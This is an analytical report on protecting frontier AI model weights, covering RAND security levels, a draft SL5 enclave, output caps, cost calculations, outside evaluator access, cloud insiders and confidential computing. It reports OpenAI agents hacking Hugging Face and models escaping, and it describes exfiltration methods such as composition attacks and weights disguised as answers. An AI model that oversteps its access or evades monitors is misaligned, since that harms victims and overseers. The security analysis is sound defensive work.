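The three designs change when the likely attacker is a state. At SL4, RAND requires every connection to the outside to pass through specialized hardware that can't run arbitrary code. The hardware would support only simple requests to use the model and, if necessary, to train or fine-tune it. This seems to leave little room for a server that accepts any program a researcher sends from outside. RAND also wants at least 24 hours to pass before a change to the interface's code takes effect, so that several people have time to notice a malicious change. To test the boundary, the company would install software inside it that keeps trying to copy itself out, and a team of people would look for other ways to get the software out.

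For SL5, RAND offers two ways to store the weights. One is a completely isolated network that would house training and at least part of research. Several people would review any data before it left the network. The data would leave on encrypted media that each held no more than a hundredth of the weights, with a total limit of 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, data equal to 60% of a 1-terabyte model could still leave in a year, so the company would depend heavily on the reviewers.

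The other is a new kind of hardware security module, or HSM. Existing HSMs are sealed devices that companies use to store encryption keys, and they can use a key without revealing it. RAND's version would hold the weights in the same way and allow only inference and restricted fine-tuning. Nobody in the company could get the weights out, so the number of people who used the device would matter much less. But RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and listed many unsolved design questions, such as how to keep anyone from extracting the weights through gradients. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 experts and placed a "tamper-proof secure weight module", which still has to be designed and built, eighth among the most important projects in AI security.

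### The Weight Enclave

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues combines parts of all three designs in a "Weight Enclave". This is an isolated network in one building that holds the weights and every system that must read them, including those for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. A larger isolated network surrounds it and can reach secured offices in other cities through encrypted links. Work that doesn't need direct access to the weights takes place in this larger network.

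Suppose a researcher in one of those offices wants to measure something inside the model. She submits her code, and the company tests it and adds a cryptographic signature. The chips in the enclave run only code with a valid signature. Her code runs next to the weights, and the system shrinks the results before they leave, for instance by combining them into totals or removing the long reasoning text that some models write before they answer. The reduced results leave through a connection whose bandwidth is physically limited. The enclave could also keep most of the AI's own research work inside. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the protected model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models in the larger network would carry out.

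The draft also calls for monitoring, including searches for data hidden inside innocent-looking output, but the bandwidth limit still holds if the monitoring fails to catch an attack.

Researchers would lose the freedom to run any code they like, which Nevo's capped server allows. Someone exploring a model may rewrite a script dozens of times a day. If testing and signing took a day for each version, the enclave would suit planned experiments much better than exploration.

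Signatures also leave chips open to what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which an attacker combines permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. For example, the chips have to allow matrix multiplication because every language model relies on it. But multiplying a matrix of weights by the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, gives back the weights unchanged. An attacker who controlled the computer that sends instructions to the chips could order this multiplication and then a permitted operation that exports the result.

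The draft describes two possible defenses. The chip's built-in software could check that operations arrive in an approved order. Alternatively, programmers could merge many operations into one larger program and verify that it leaks nothing, alone or combined with others. Thiergart and colleagues say current hardware lacks protection against composition attacks, and they list as an open question whether such defenses are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. Until such defenses exist, the bandwidth limit would at least slow an attacker who found a working sequence of operations.

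The limit also makes it difficult to train a model across several sites. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Chips that train a model together normally exchange huge amounts of data, so the draft acknowledges that such training may be infeasible. It includes a speculative alternative in which the sites synchronize once a day by transporting the media between them. It also does not settle how much data an enclave should be allowed to release.

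### Do rate limits work?

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about output rate limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that a company could adopt without significantly restricting legitimate work. Others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. RAND doesn't detail either side's arguments, but the calculations above suggest what they could be.

A cap on outgoing data works the same way against a bribed employee, a stolen account and an unknown software flaw, as long as the data has to cross the boundary. It also gives the company more time to detect an attack. The hackers who broke into US government departments through SolarWinds software updates had about 14 months of undetected access, according to Rodriguez and Harris. In that time, an attacker could copy a 1-terabyte model many times over if there were no cap, but would get less than 12 gigabytes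 under a cap of 1% a year. RAND doubts that such a small part of the weights would be useful.

Critics can reply that the result depends on where the company sets the cap. At 5% a year, the same attacker would get 58 gigabytes, which is only 6% of the full file but nearly all of the smallest version in the earlier table, a quarter of the model stored at 4 bits. A cap also covers only the exits where it is applied, so it wouldn't stop someone from walking out with a backup. And an attacker might use the model's permitted answers to train an imitation without needing the weights.

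The two camps may disagree about how much a cap would disrupt work because they had different caps in mind. A cap on research servers alone, as at SL3, would not affect customers and seems tolerable for evaluations, most fine-tuning and some interpretability work. The SL4 cap covers all continuous connections, possibly including those that serve customers. Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of answers a day. If all of it came from one protected system with a 1-terabyte model, it would use up a yearly allowance of 5% of the model's size in four days. The critics are clearly right about a strict cap on a popular product. The supporters have a good case for a cap on research servers, though they would still have to account for lost research time.

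Both sides' arguments depend on how large the model is compared with the output people need. Thiergart and colleagues assume that protected models are substantially larger, and say a company would need other controls if they weren't. RAND warns that rate limits may become unworkable if much smaller models become dangerous. For a 10-gigabyte model, capping output at 1% of the model's size per year would leave the entire company about 25 bits per second, or roughly three characters of plain text each second.

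## The case that strict limits cost too much research and outside scrutiny

Narrow interfaces are least suitable for engineers who debug training runs, and delaying those engineers can leave thousands of expensive chips idle. Critics of strict limits expect smaller delays across much of an AI company's other work. Model developers, infrastructure engineers and interpretability researchers use the weights in some form every day, so they would often run into even a minor obstacle. Critics also fear that fewer people, inside and outside the company, would be able to notice that something is wrong with a model.

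### Why AI companies value speed

Suppose a researcher tries 20 small changes to an experiment each day, and a new interface adds a ten-minute wait to each. She could lose more than three hours a day, though she can do other work during some of the waits. She may also stop trying ideas that probably won't work, one of which might have led to a breakthrough. The company wouldn't know about that loss because she never ran the experiment.

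Delays matter more when rivals are close behind. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. He thinks they care more about speed than about security, even against the country's greatest adversaries. A Reuters report of November 2026, carried by NDTV, included his statement and similar complaints from staff who had raised security concerns and concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the program is working. DePue described the leaders' priorities but didn't estimate how much any particular security measure would slow them down.

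Critics also argue that secrecy makes a company a worse place to do research. According to NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture to attract staff and encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs. AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their work openly. Researchers who need permission to see a colleague's results may leave for a rival, and those who stay may miss results that would have solved their own problems.

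But a company can restrict the weights without restricting conversation. Someone who isn't allowed to copy the file can still discuss how the model was trained and where it fails. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* defines a separate set of five levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for protecting research ideas. It says a company might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its ideas. ISL2 includes standard security practices, such as disk encryption and staff training, but it only informally limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. RAND expects security to conflict with productivity more sharply for ideas than for weights, because protecting ideas means restricting more of people's daily work. The argument about open culture is therefore stronger against dividing up knowledge than against limiting who can copy the weights to a short list of people.

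Critics can answer that protecting the weights is hard to separate in practice from protecting the techniques behind them. RAND notes that access to the weights can reveal some of those techniques, which gives a company a reason to guard both. The SL4 benchmark in RAND's 2024 report also calls for companies to put preventing leaks ahead of their other goals, which may lead security teams to restrict more than the weights file.

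### What the experts disagree about

The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. At SL4 and SL5, the most controversial measures were those that experts expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. They disagreed widely about how costly, necessary or beneficial such measures would be. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Both opinions weaken the case for SL5, because its extra restrictions would be unnecessary if SL3 were enough and futile if no system could stop those states.

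RAND itself acknowledges that SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than the levels below it. At SL5, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in a product.

The experts in RAND's later study of research ideas disagreed less. They generally didn't deny either the need for security or the expense of strong measures, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justify the expense at a particular company. RAND expects ISL1 and ISL2 to be a minimal burden, and expects people to start noticing constraints on their work at ISL3. At ISL5, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, which RAND considers especially difficult in AI because researchers often combine ideas from several areas. The company might also ban researchers from traveling and house them on site.

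### What nobody has measured

Both RAND studies report what experts believe about productivity, but neither measures how much work people lose when they can no longer read the weights. The one related figure in the press reports comes from a person familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that in August 2026 OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to NDTV. That is a large share, but the engineers were reassigned to security in general, at a company responding to serious incidents, so the figure doesn't show how much slower a researcher works through a narrow interface.

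Studies of secrecy in other fields could only partly fill the gap. When the US government orders an inventor to keep a patent application secret, other inventors can't learn from the idea or build on it. But an AI researcher who can't open the weights file may still know exactly how the model works. Any fall in inventions under secrecy orders would therefore be better evidence about the harm of restricting who knows an idea than about the harm of restricting who can access the weights. Studies of programmers who wait for permission to use a system would be more relevant, but that delay is usually temporary, whereas a narrow interface limits every result a researcher can get.

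An AI company could measure how much the new interface slows research by moving some teams to it a few months before the others. Comparing the teams' output would probably not work. If researchers' output typically differs from the average by half, the company would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a 5% difference. It would learn more by timing each access request, recording the requests that people abandon, and counting the hours that chips sit idle while an engineer waits for approval.

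### The June 2026 export-control letter

One company suddenly had to cut off some of its staff from its own models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and barred its foreign employees from them. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

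The episode is only a partial test of the proposal to restrict access to weights. The letter stopped people from using the models at all, while a short access list would let nearly everyone keep using them through an interface. The letter also selected people by nationality, so it would have excluded a foreign engineer who was essential to a project but not a US colleague who didn't need the model. Homeland Security Newswire doesn't report how many hours of work were lost, and even a precise count would probably understate how much work a permanent rule would prevent, because the episode lasted 18 days and people can postpone some work for that long or do it with an older model.

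Homeland Security Newswire, citing a report in The Information, says that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US laboratories from the most advanced models, and that the industry objected strongly enough to keep the idea out of an executive order that June. AI companies evidently expected to lose a lot if many of their staff could no longer use the models. They might object much less if the same people could use the models but not copy them.

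The episode also partly supports advocates of access control, since a company whose systems recorded each user's identity and permissions might have been able to comply without cutting off everyone. But a narrow interface alone wouldn't have satisfied the letter, which covered access to the models in any form. Homeland Security Newswire adds that even a model's answers can sometimes count as export-controlled technology, for example during a test of its knowledge of biological weapons. It recommends that the government publish a risk-based framework for vetting foreign staff, and notes that under a presidential memorandum from the week before the letter, agencies may offer AI companies help with vetting.

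### A break-even calculation

Without measurements, a company can still work out how large the benefit would have to be. Suppose that 300 researchers lose full read access, that each loses 5% of her working time as a result, and that each costs the company $1 million a year. The lost time costs

300 × 5% × $1 million = $15 million a year.

Suppose also that a theft of the weights would cost the company $1 billion. The limits pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of a theft by

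$15 million ÷ $1 billion = 1.5 percentage points.

The same calculation works for one person. Taking away a researcher's access costs $50,000 a year in lost time, which is worthwhile if her yearly chance of causing a leak is above one in 20,000. Few companies could be confident that anyone's risk is lower than that, especially since it includes the chance of a leak through her account if it is stolen.

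If 320 people have access and each has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 27%. Removing access for 300 of them reduces it to 2%. That 25-point drop is worth about $250 million a year, roughly 17 times the cost of the lost time.

Critics can fairly say that this leaves out most of the cost. Building and maintaining the interfaces might take 20 engineers at $1 million each. Chips may also stand idle while engineers wait for access. For a cluster of 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an idle day costs $4.8 million, so four such days a year would cost about $19 million. These additions bring the total to $54 million, and to justify that, the limits have to reduce the chance of a theft by 5.4 percentage points.

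If each person adds a 0.1% risk of a leak, the measure still pays for itself several times over. At 0.01%, removing the 300 people's access reduces the chance of a leak by only about 3 percentage points, which is worth $30 million. That covers the researchers' lost time but not the full $54 million cost. The benefit is also smaller if a thief who can't recruit or hack one of these people gets the weights another way.

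### If the cost is months of lost lead

Salaries may be a poor measure of what a company loses, because its researchers may be valuable mainly for keeping it ahead of its rivals. If 5% less working time means 5% slower progress, the company makes 11.4 months of progress in a year, 0.6 months less than it otherwise would have.

RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A company that falls 0.6 months behind in algorithms therefore needs 2^(0.6/8) times as much computing power to keep up, or about 5% more. If it spends $10 billion a year on computing, the extra cost is about $530 million. To justify that cost, limits on access would have to reduce the chance of a $1 billion theft by 53 percentage points, which is twice the reduction in the example with 320 people.

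However, a theft can also shrink a company's lead, so it is inconsistent to value the delay this way and still value the theft at $1 billion. Suppose stealing the weights moves a rival forward by six months. If the limits delay the company by 0.6 months a year, they break even when they lower the annual chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. This comparison makes the limits look somewhat better than they are, because a slowdown sets the company back against all its rivals, while a theft helps only the thief and anyone the thief shares the model with.

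The overall slowdown also depends on how many people the limits affect. If the 300 researchers are a fifth of the people whose work determines the company's progress, that progress slows by 1%, or about 0.12 months a year.

| Yearly cost of the limits | Loss from a theft | Fall in yearly chance of theft needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million in lost time | $1 billion | 1.5 points |
| $54 million, with interfaces and idle chips | $1 billion | 5.4 points |
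| 0.6 months of lead, priced at $530 million | $1 billion | 53 points |
| 0.6 months of lead | 6 months of lead | 10 points |
| 0.12 months of lead | 6 months of lead | 2 points |

How much strict limits slow research depends mostly on whether the hours staff lose add up to months of delay. If a company has more ideas than chips to test them on, a researcher who loses 5% of their working time may hardly delay anything. If everyone is waiting for one engineer to repair a training run, each hour she loses can delay the whole company by an hour. A company could therefore protect most of its lead by quickly granting exceptions for a few critical jobs, although an attacker would look for those exceptions.

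These sums cover only the company's own losses. If a stolen model would also do $10 billion of harm to the public, for instance through cyberattacks, the total loss from a theft is $11 billion. Even the $530 million cost is worth paying if it lowers the chance of theft by about 5 percentage points. A company under pressure from its competitors has little reason to count harm to the public, which is one way to understand DePue's remark.

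His remark also suggests that how much strict limits hurt a company depends on what its rivals do. A company that adopts them alone may fall behind. If all the leading companies adopted the same limits, none would lose ground to the others, but they could still lose ground to developers in countries without such rules. Critics who think the lead over those countries matters most would count that as a public harm as well.

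### Fewer people to notice a problem

The formula for the chance of a leak also gives the chance that somebody notices a flaw in a model. If each person with access has a 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw, a group of 500 will almost certainly find it, while a group of 20 has only a 33% chance. Critics can therefore use Nevo's argument against strict limits, because each person the company removes from the list is one fewer who might notice a flaw and report it.

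The loss of research and outside scrutiny is a strong objection to limits on using a model, but a weaker one to limits on copying its weights, because most flaws show up in what a model does. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers investigated by reading the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out as it works), The Wall Street Journal reported that October. A company could, for example, let 500 people read such records but let only 20 copy the weights.

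Some stricter designs would make even this harder. The Weight Enclave in the draft SL5 standard may remove long reasoning text from results before they leave, to save bandwidth. The OpenAI investigators relied on that text, so people doing similar work would need to be inside the enclave or have an exception to the limit.

A commenter on the forum post *Model access for third-parties* considers it plausible that the leading AI company will let only a shrinking group of employees use its best model, possibly in a secret part of the company. Safety researchers outside that group could then know little more about the model than the public does.

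### The dismissals at OpenAI

People who notice a problem must also be willing to report it. In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking its models' internal designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

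OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that the company did not dismiss the researchers for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on the app Signal. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

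The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had warned colleagues about new model designs that could be more capable but harder to understand or control. Balesni says the company had authorized him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a proposal on the subject. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

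Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to the email, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. The suspected leak concerned model designs, not weights, but the dispute may have made other staff more cautious. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, so his report is weak evidence of how common that fear is, although it would be a natural reaction to seeing three outspoken colleagues lose their jobs.

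A technical limit on copying the weights might reduce this kind of conflict. If an employee's account can't copy the file, the company has less reason to suspect her of copying it or to search her phone. Removing access that people don't need can also protect them. If Wang's account is correct, granting her request would have prevented the incident with the email.

Neither step helps with ideas that people carry in their heads. For those, Korbak wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may deal with outside auditors. RAND includes whistleblower protection in its ISL2 measures, which suggests that staff need a safe way to report problems even at this fairly basic level of secrecy.

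### What outside researchers need

Outside evaluators would benefit from access that security staff would prefer not to give. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to reconcile these interests in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts. Google supported the project, though the paper doesn't necessarily represent its views. According to the paper, developers currently restrict access for fear of theft, and evaluators lack the information they need.

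The paper uses three levels of access defined by other researchers. The last column of the table compares these levels with the interfaces that RAND and Nevo propose.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Would a narrow interface be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, or black-box | The model's answers and basic documents | Yes, since customers already have one |
| AL2, or grey-box | Also token probabilities, some internal activations, fine-tuning and fuller documents | Mostly, with approved functions and a cap on output |
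| AL3, or white-box | Also the weights, all activations and gradients, and the training data | Only if the evaluator works on a capped server or in a sealed room |

Evaluators want more than AL1 because they can ask a model only a limited number of questions, and their assumptions influence which ones they choose. A model could pass every test and still behave dangerously in a situation nobody thought to try. Hurel and colleagues also cite research suggesting that evaluators who see only inputs and outputs may misidentify what caused an answer. With access to the model's internals, they could check whether their explanation is right.

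The paper names seven security risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work is finished. It rates how serious each would be for different types of access and assigns the countermeasures to the developer, the evaluator or both. One principle is to give access for a limited time. The paper doesn't settle how much access is "sufficient", a word that Europe's code of practice for AI developers uses but doesn't define. A company and an evaluator could therefore both adopt the paper's framework and still disagree about what the evaluator should see.

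Many outsiders need something simpler than the weights. *Model access for third-parties*, written in mid-2026, lists five reasons why they might fall behind a company's own staff:

- The company never releases its best model.
- It releases the model months later.
- It adds safeguards that block legitimate research.
- It charges too much or limits how much people can use.
- It doesn't let outsiders fine-tune the model.

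An access list for the raw weights would not directly cause any of these. The post predicts that public models will be three to six months behind the best internal ones, and argues that this delay will matter more as AI speeds up research. It cites one forecast in which the best model of February 2029 makes software research 84 times faster, while a model three months older makes it nine times faster. Such numbers are highly speculative, but they explain why some safety researchers care more about using the newest model than about reading any model's weights.

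### METR's access inside the companies

The nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI models and assesses their risks, has had unusually deep access to AI companies. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees.

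Anthropic calls this "employee-like access", but The Wall Street Journal reports that it told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Groups in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Six people at one organization can't replace the variety of outside researchers who might want to examine a model.

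METR had shown earlier that outsiders could do useful work at several companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. In separate projects, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. METR says both projects found new vulnerabilities in security and monitoring systems, so the outsiders' access may well have made the companies safer.

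OpenAI was more cautious about the Hugging Face investigation. Its vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI eventually allowed what The Wall Street Journal calls a limited inquiry. In a later pilot with METR and Redwood, OpenAI redacted some of the findings that METR could share.

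Giving outsiders access also gives attackers more targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key for using public models and another in which they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. If the attackers had stolen a key to a narrow interface at an AI company, they could have used the model until someone cancelled the key. If METR had held a copy of the weights and they had stolen it, they could have kept using the model indefinitely.

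### Whether better interfaces would let more people in

Supporters of narrow interfaces can answer much of the objection about scrutiny by pointing out that these interfaces would also make outside access safer. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* expects AI companies to rely less over time on trusting their employees and more on limiting the harm that an enemy with an employee's access could do. A company that has built such an interface for its staff can open it to outsiders at relatively low additional cost. The commenter thinks the company could probably add one outsider for every five employees with access without much additional risk.

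Giving outsiders access would have some drawbacks. If they share a fixed yearly limit on output with employees, adding one outsider for every five employees leaves each person with a sixth less data. The commenter also warns that interfaces for fine-tuning could leak trade secrets and make misuse easier. But the company could monitor the outsiders' accounts and close them if necessary.

However, a company with a good interface may still keep outsiders away for other reasons, such as avoiding embarrassing findings or protecting its designs. Protecting designs conflicts particularly with interpretability research, because studying a model's activations can often reveal how many layers it has and how large they are. An interface that perfectly protects the weights would still reveal part of the architecture, which Anthropic doesn't want its staff to share even with METR.

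## The case that counting people misses serving copies, cloud staff and AI agents

Suppose an AI company lets only 20 employees copy its weights and gives everyone else a narrow interface. Technicians at a cloud company may still be able to open the machines that run the model, and a program that does engineering work for the company may have permission to load a checkpoint. None of them is among the 20. Critics who raise this point also want to reduce access, but they think the company should count every person and program that could reach any copy, not just its authorized employees.

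### How public demand multiplies copies

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. If a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, a 1-terabyte model needs at least 13 chips, and in practice more like 16, because the chips also store the conversations they are processing. Engineers can split each layer's matrices across chips, which each multiply their own slice and then combine the results. They can also put the early layers on some chips and the later layers on others. The chips exchange results for every token, so they sit close together and use very fast links.

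Someone who reads the memory of one chip gets only about a sixteenth of the model. An administrator who controls the whole group of chips can read all of it, so the group counts as one serving copy.

Each group can serve only so many users at once. If a group produces 10,000 tokens per second across all its users, a service that produces one million tokens per second needs 100 groups, or 1,600 chips, and has 100 serving copies. If demand doubles, so does the number of copies, even if the list of authorized employees stays the same. A company that spreads the groups over ten data centers probably also stores the weights file at each one, because machines that restart have to load it from somewhere nearby.

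AI companies publish little about which buildings hold their weights. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, inferred that the weights of Anthropic's Claude models are in a large number of Amazon and Google data centers, because both companies sell access to Claude in many cloud regions. He drew the same conclusion about Microsoft, which had just announced that it would offer Claude.

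His inference is reasonable but imprecise. A region usually contains several data centers, and some of them may not hold the model. A cloud company can also accept a request in one region and process it in another. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied to the post but said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

### Output caps on a public service

An output rate limit can make a theft from a research server take decades. It is much weaker on a public service, which has to send out a lot of data just to do its job. At one million tokens per second and 2 bytes per token, the service sends out

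1,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 megabytes per second,

so it takes

1 terabyte ÷ 2 megabytes per second = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days,

to send out as much ordinary text as there is data in the weights file. The assumed rate is about 14 times what Nevo estimated for ChatGPT in 2024. At his rate it would take 80 days. At one million tokens per second, the service would use up a yearly allowance of 5% of the model's size, RAND's example for SL4, in seven hours.

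This calculation compares only volumes. It doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct the weights from the text, because an answer depends on the weights but doesn't normally contain them. The volume matters if an attacker has taken over the serving machines. The attacker could then disguise pieces of the weights as answers and send them to accounts they control, and a cap high enough for normal traffic would let those pieces through.

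| What limits the attacker | Speed | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary 10-gigabit link with no cap | 1.25 GB/s | 13 minutes |
| A cap at the whole service's normal output | 2 MB/s | 5.8 days |
| A cap at one group's normal output | 20 KB/s | 19 months |
| A cap of 1% of the model's size per year | 10 GB a year | 100 years |

A cap on a public service is therefore still useful, since it can lengthen the time needed to steal the weights from minutes to days. Separate caps for each group are better, because an attacker who controls only one group would need 19 months to take the full file, or about five months for a 4-bit version. An attacker who controlled every group could finish in six days, but only by replacing all the answers, which customers would notice at once. Replacing one answer in a hundred would stretch the theft to 19 months again.

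The draft SL5 standard avoids the problem by keeping customers off its isolated network. According to Thiergart and colleagues, that network has no publicly accessible systems and supports only development, training and internal use. They have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling it. Such a company could keep that model on the isolated network and sell a weaker one. This would protect the best weights but widen the gap between the models employees can study and those outside safety researchers can study. A company that wants to sell its best model needs another way to protect the serving copies.

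### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud hosts

Cloud technicians replace failed parts, and administrators update the software that manages the machines. The AI developer didn't hire these people and may not know their names. They can do their jobs without permission to read the weights, but they may have physical or administrative access to machines that store the weights.

Habryka's post started a public argument about whether Anthropic's security standard covered such people. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time, Anthropic committed to protecting certain models against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams", through a standard called ASL-3. Habryka argued that this had to include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive ordered a theft, he wrote, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access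 logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine, and then read the weights from memory. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy.

He didn't think such a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He criticized Anthropic for promising more than it could deliver, but he didn't consider its choice especially reckless.

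Anthropic's staff disagreed with him. Clinton wrote that the company extends ASL-3 protections to everywhere it deploys its models, including clouds. In its report on meeting the standard, Anthropic says partners that host its models must have equivalent controls, including audit logs, approval before anyone gets access to a deployment, and protection against their own insiders.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, instead answered that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic had changed a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" from the ASL-3 standard. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

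The argument then moved to who counts as an insider. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Habryka said readers would take "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and would expect 50 to 100 people to fit the definition. He estimated that it would include 2,000 to 3,000 people if it also covered those at the cloud companies.

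Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. He later explained that he meant only people with that authorization, not everyone who can reach the machines. His impression was that Anthropic is well protected against people who can reach the machines but aren't authorized to access the weights, though he didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security. He said he would push for clearer wording.

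Neither man offered evidence for his estimate, and the exchange doesn't establish whether a cloud technician could steal the weights. But it shows that a company's count of people with access means little unless the company defines "access".

Cloud workers left off the developer's list can add more risk than the employees on it. Suppose 50 employees each have a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, and 2,500 cloud workers each have a 0.01% chance because they would have to break through more protections. The expected number of leaks from the cloud workers is five times that from the employees.

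| Chance of a leak per cloud worker | Total risk with 50 employees on the list | Total risk with 20 employees on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 26% | 24% |
| 0.001% | 7% | 4% |

In the first row, cutting the access list from 50 employees to 20 barely reduces the risk, while making the cloud machines ten times harder to steal from reduces it from 26% to 7%. Once the machines are that secure, shortening the list removes a large part of the remaining risk. The figures for cloud workers are invented, but a company that hasn't examined its hosts can't know which row applies to it.

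### How confidential computing would help

Cloud companies can fairly object that being near a machine is very different from being able to read the data on it. Amazon designed its Nitro System, which runs the machines it rents out, so that its staff can't read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap that would undermine Amazon's claim. Habryka is concerned about people who can tamper with the hardware. He points out that Anthropic has published a paper on what would protect a model in that situation, and says most of the measures it describes aren't standard practice in data centers.

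Many of those measures belong to confidential computing. Companies can already encrypt the weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them to do calculations, and at that point an administrator may be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing closes this opening in four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software loaded on it and signs the fingerprint with that key. This is called attestation.
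3. The developer's server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If the chip is genuine and runs approved software, the server sends it the key to the weights.
4. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area and encrypts any data that leaves it.

With confidential computing, an administrator who copied memory outside the machine's protected area, or a technician who tapped a cable, would get only encrypted data. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it the fourth most important priority in AI security.

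In March 2026, though, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chips still fell short of what SL5 needs. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a secure area in the computer's main processor to protect memory and check code, so someone who broke into that area could get around the AI chip's protection. The draft standard calls for the AI chip to block access whatever the rest of the computer does. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, works this way.

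Chipmakers also don't claim that their protection withstands physical attacks, which is a serious limitation when the concern is people who work in the building. The draft calls for tamper protection around the parts of the chip where the weights are unencrypted during a calculation. A chip that detected tampering might erase its data. The draft also calls for encryption on the links between chips, because a model spread over 16 chips constantly sends data across those links. Such features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to approach chipmakers while new chips are still being designed.

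Even with perfect hardware, the list of people with access would still matter. An engineer who could get a malicious program approved, or who controlled the server that releases the keys, could still obtain the weights. The company would have to count those engineers, who may not have permission to open the file.

### AI agents with access

AI companies now also give AI agents access to their systems. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. OpenAI relies on such work too, and increased the share of its computing power used for writing internal code a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

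An agent needs credentials for the systems it works on, either its own or those of the employee who started it. Most of the 30,000 presumably can't open the weights, because most engineering tasks don't require it. But an agent that launches training runs, tests checkpoints or repairs the serving system may well need some access. Others may have permission to change the code that loads the weights, which can be equivalent to having access to the weights themselves.

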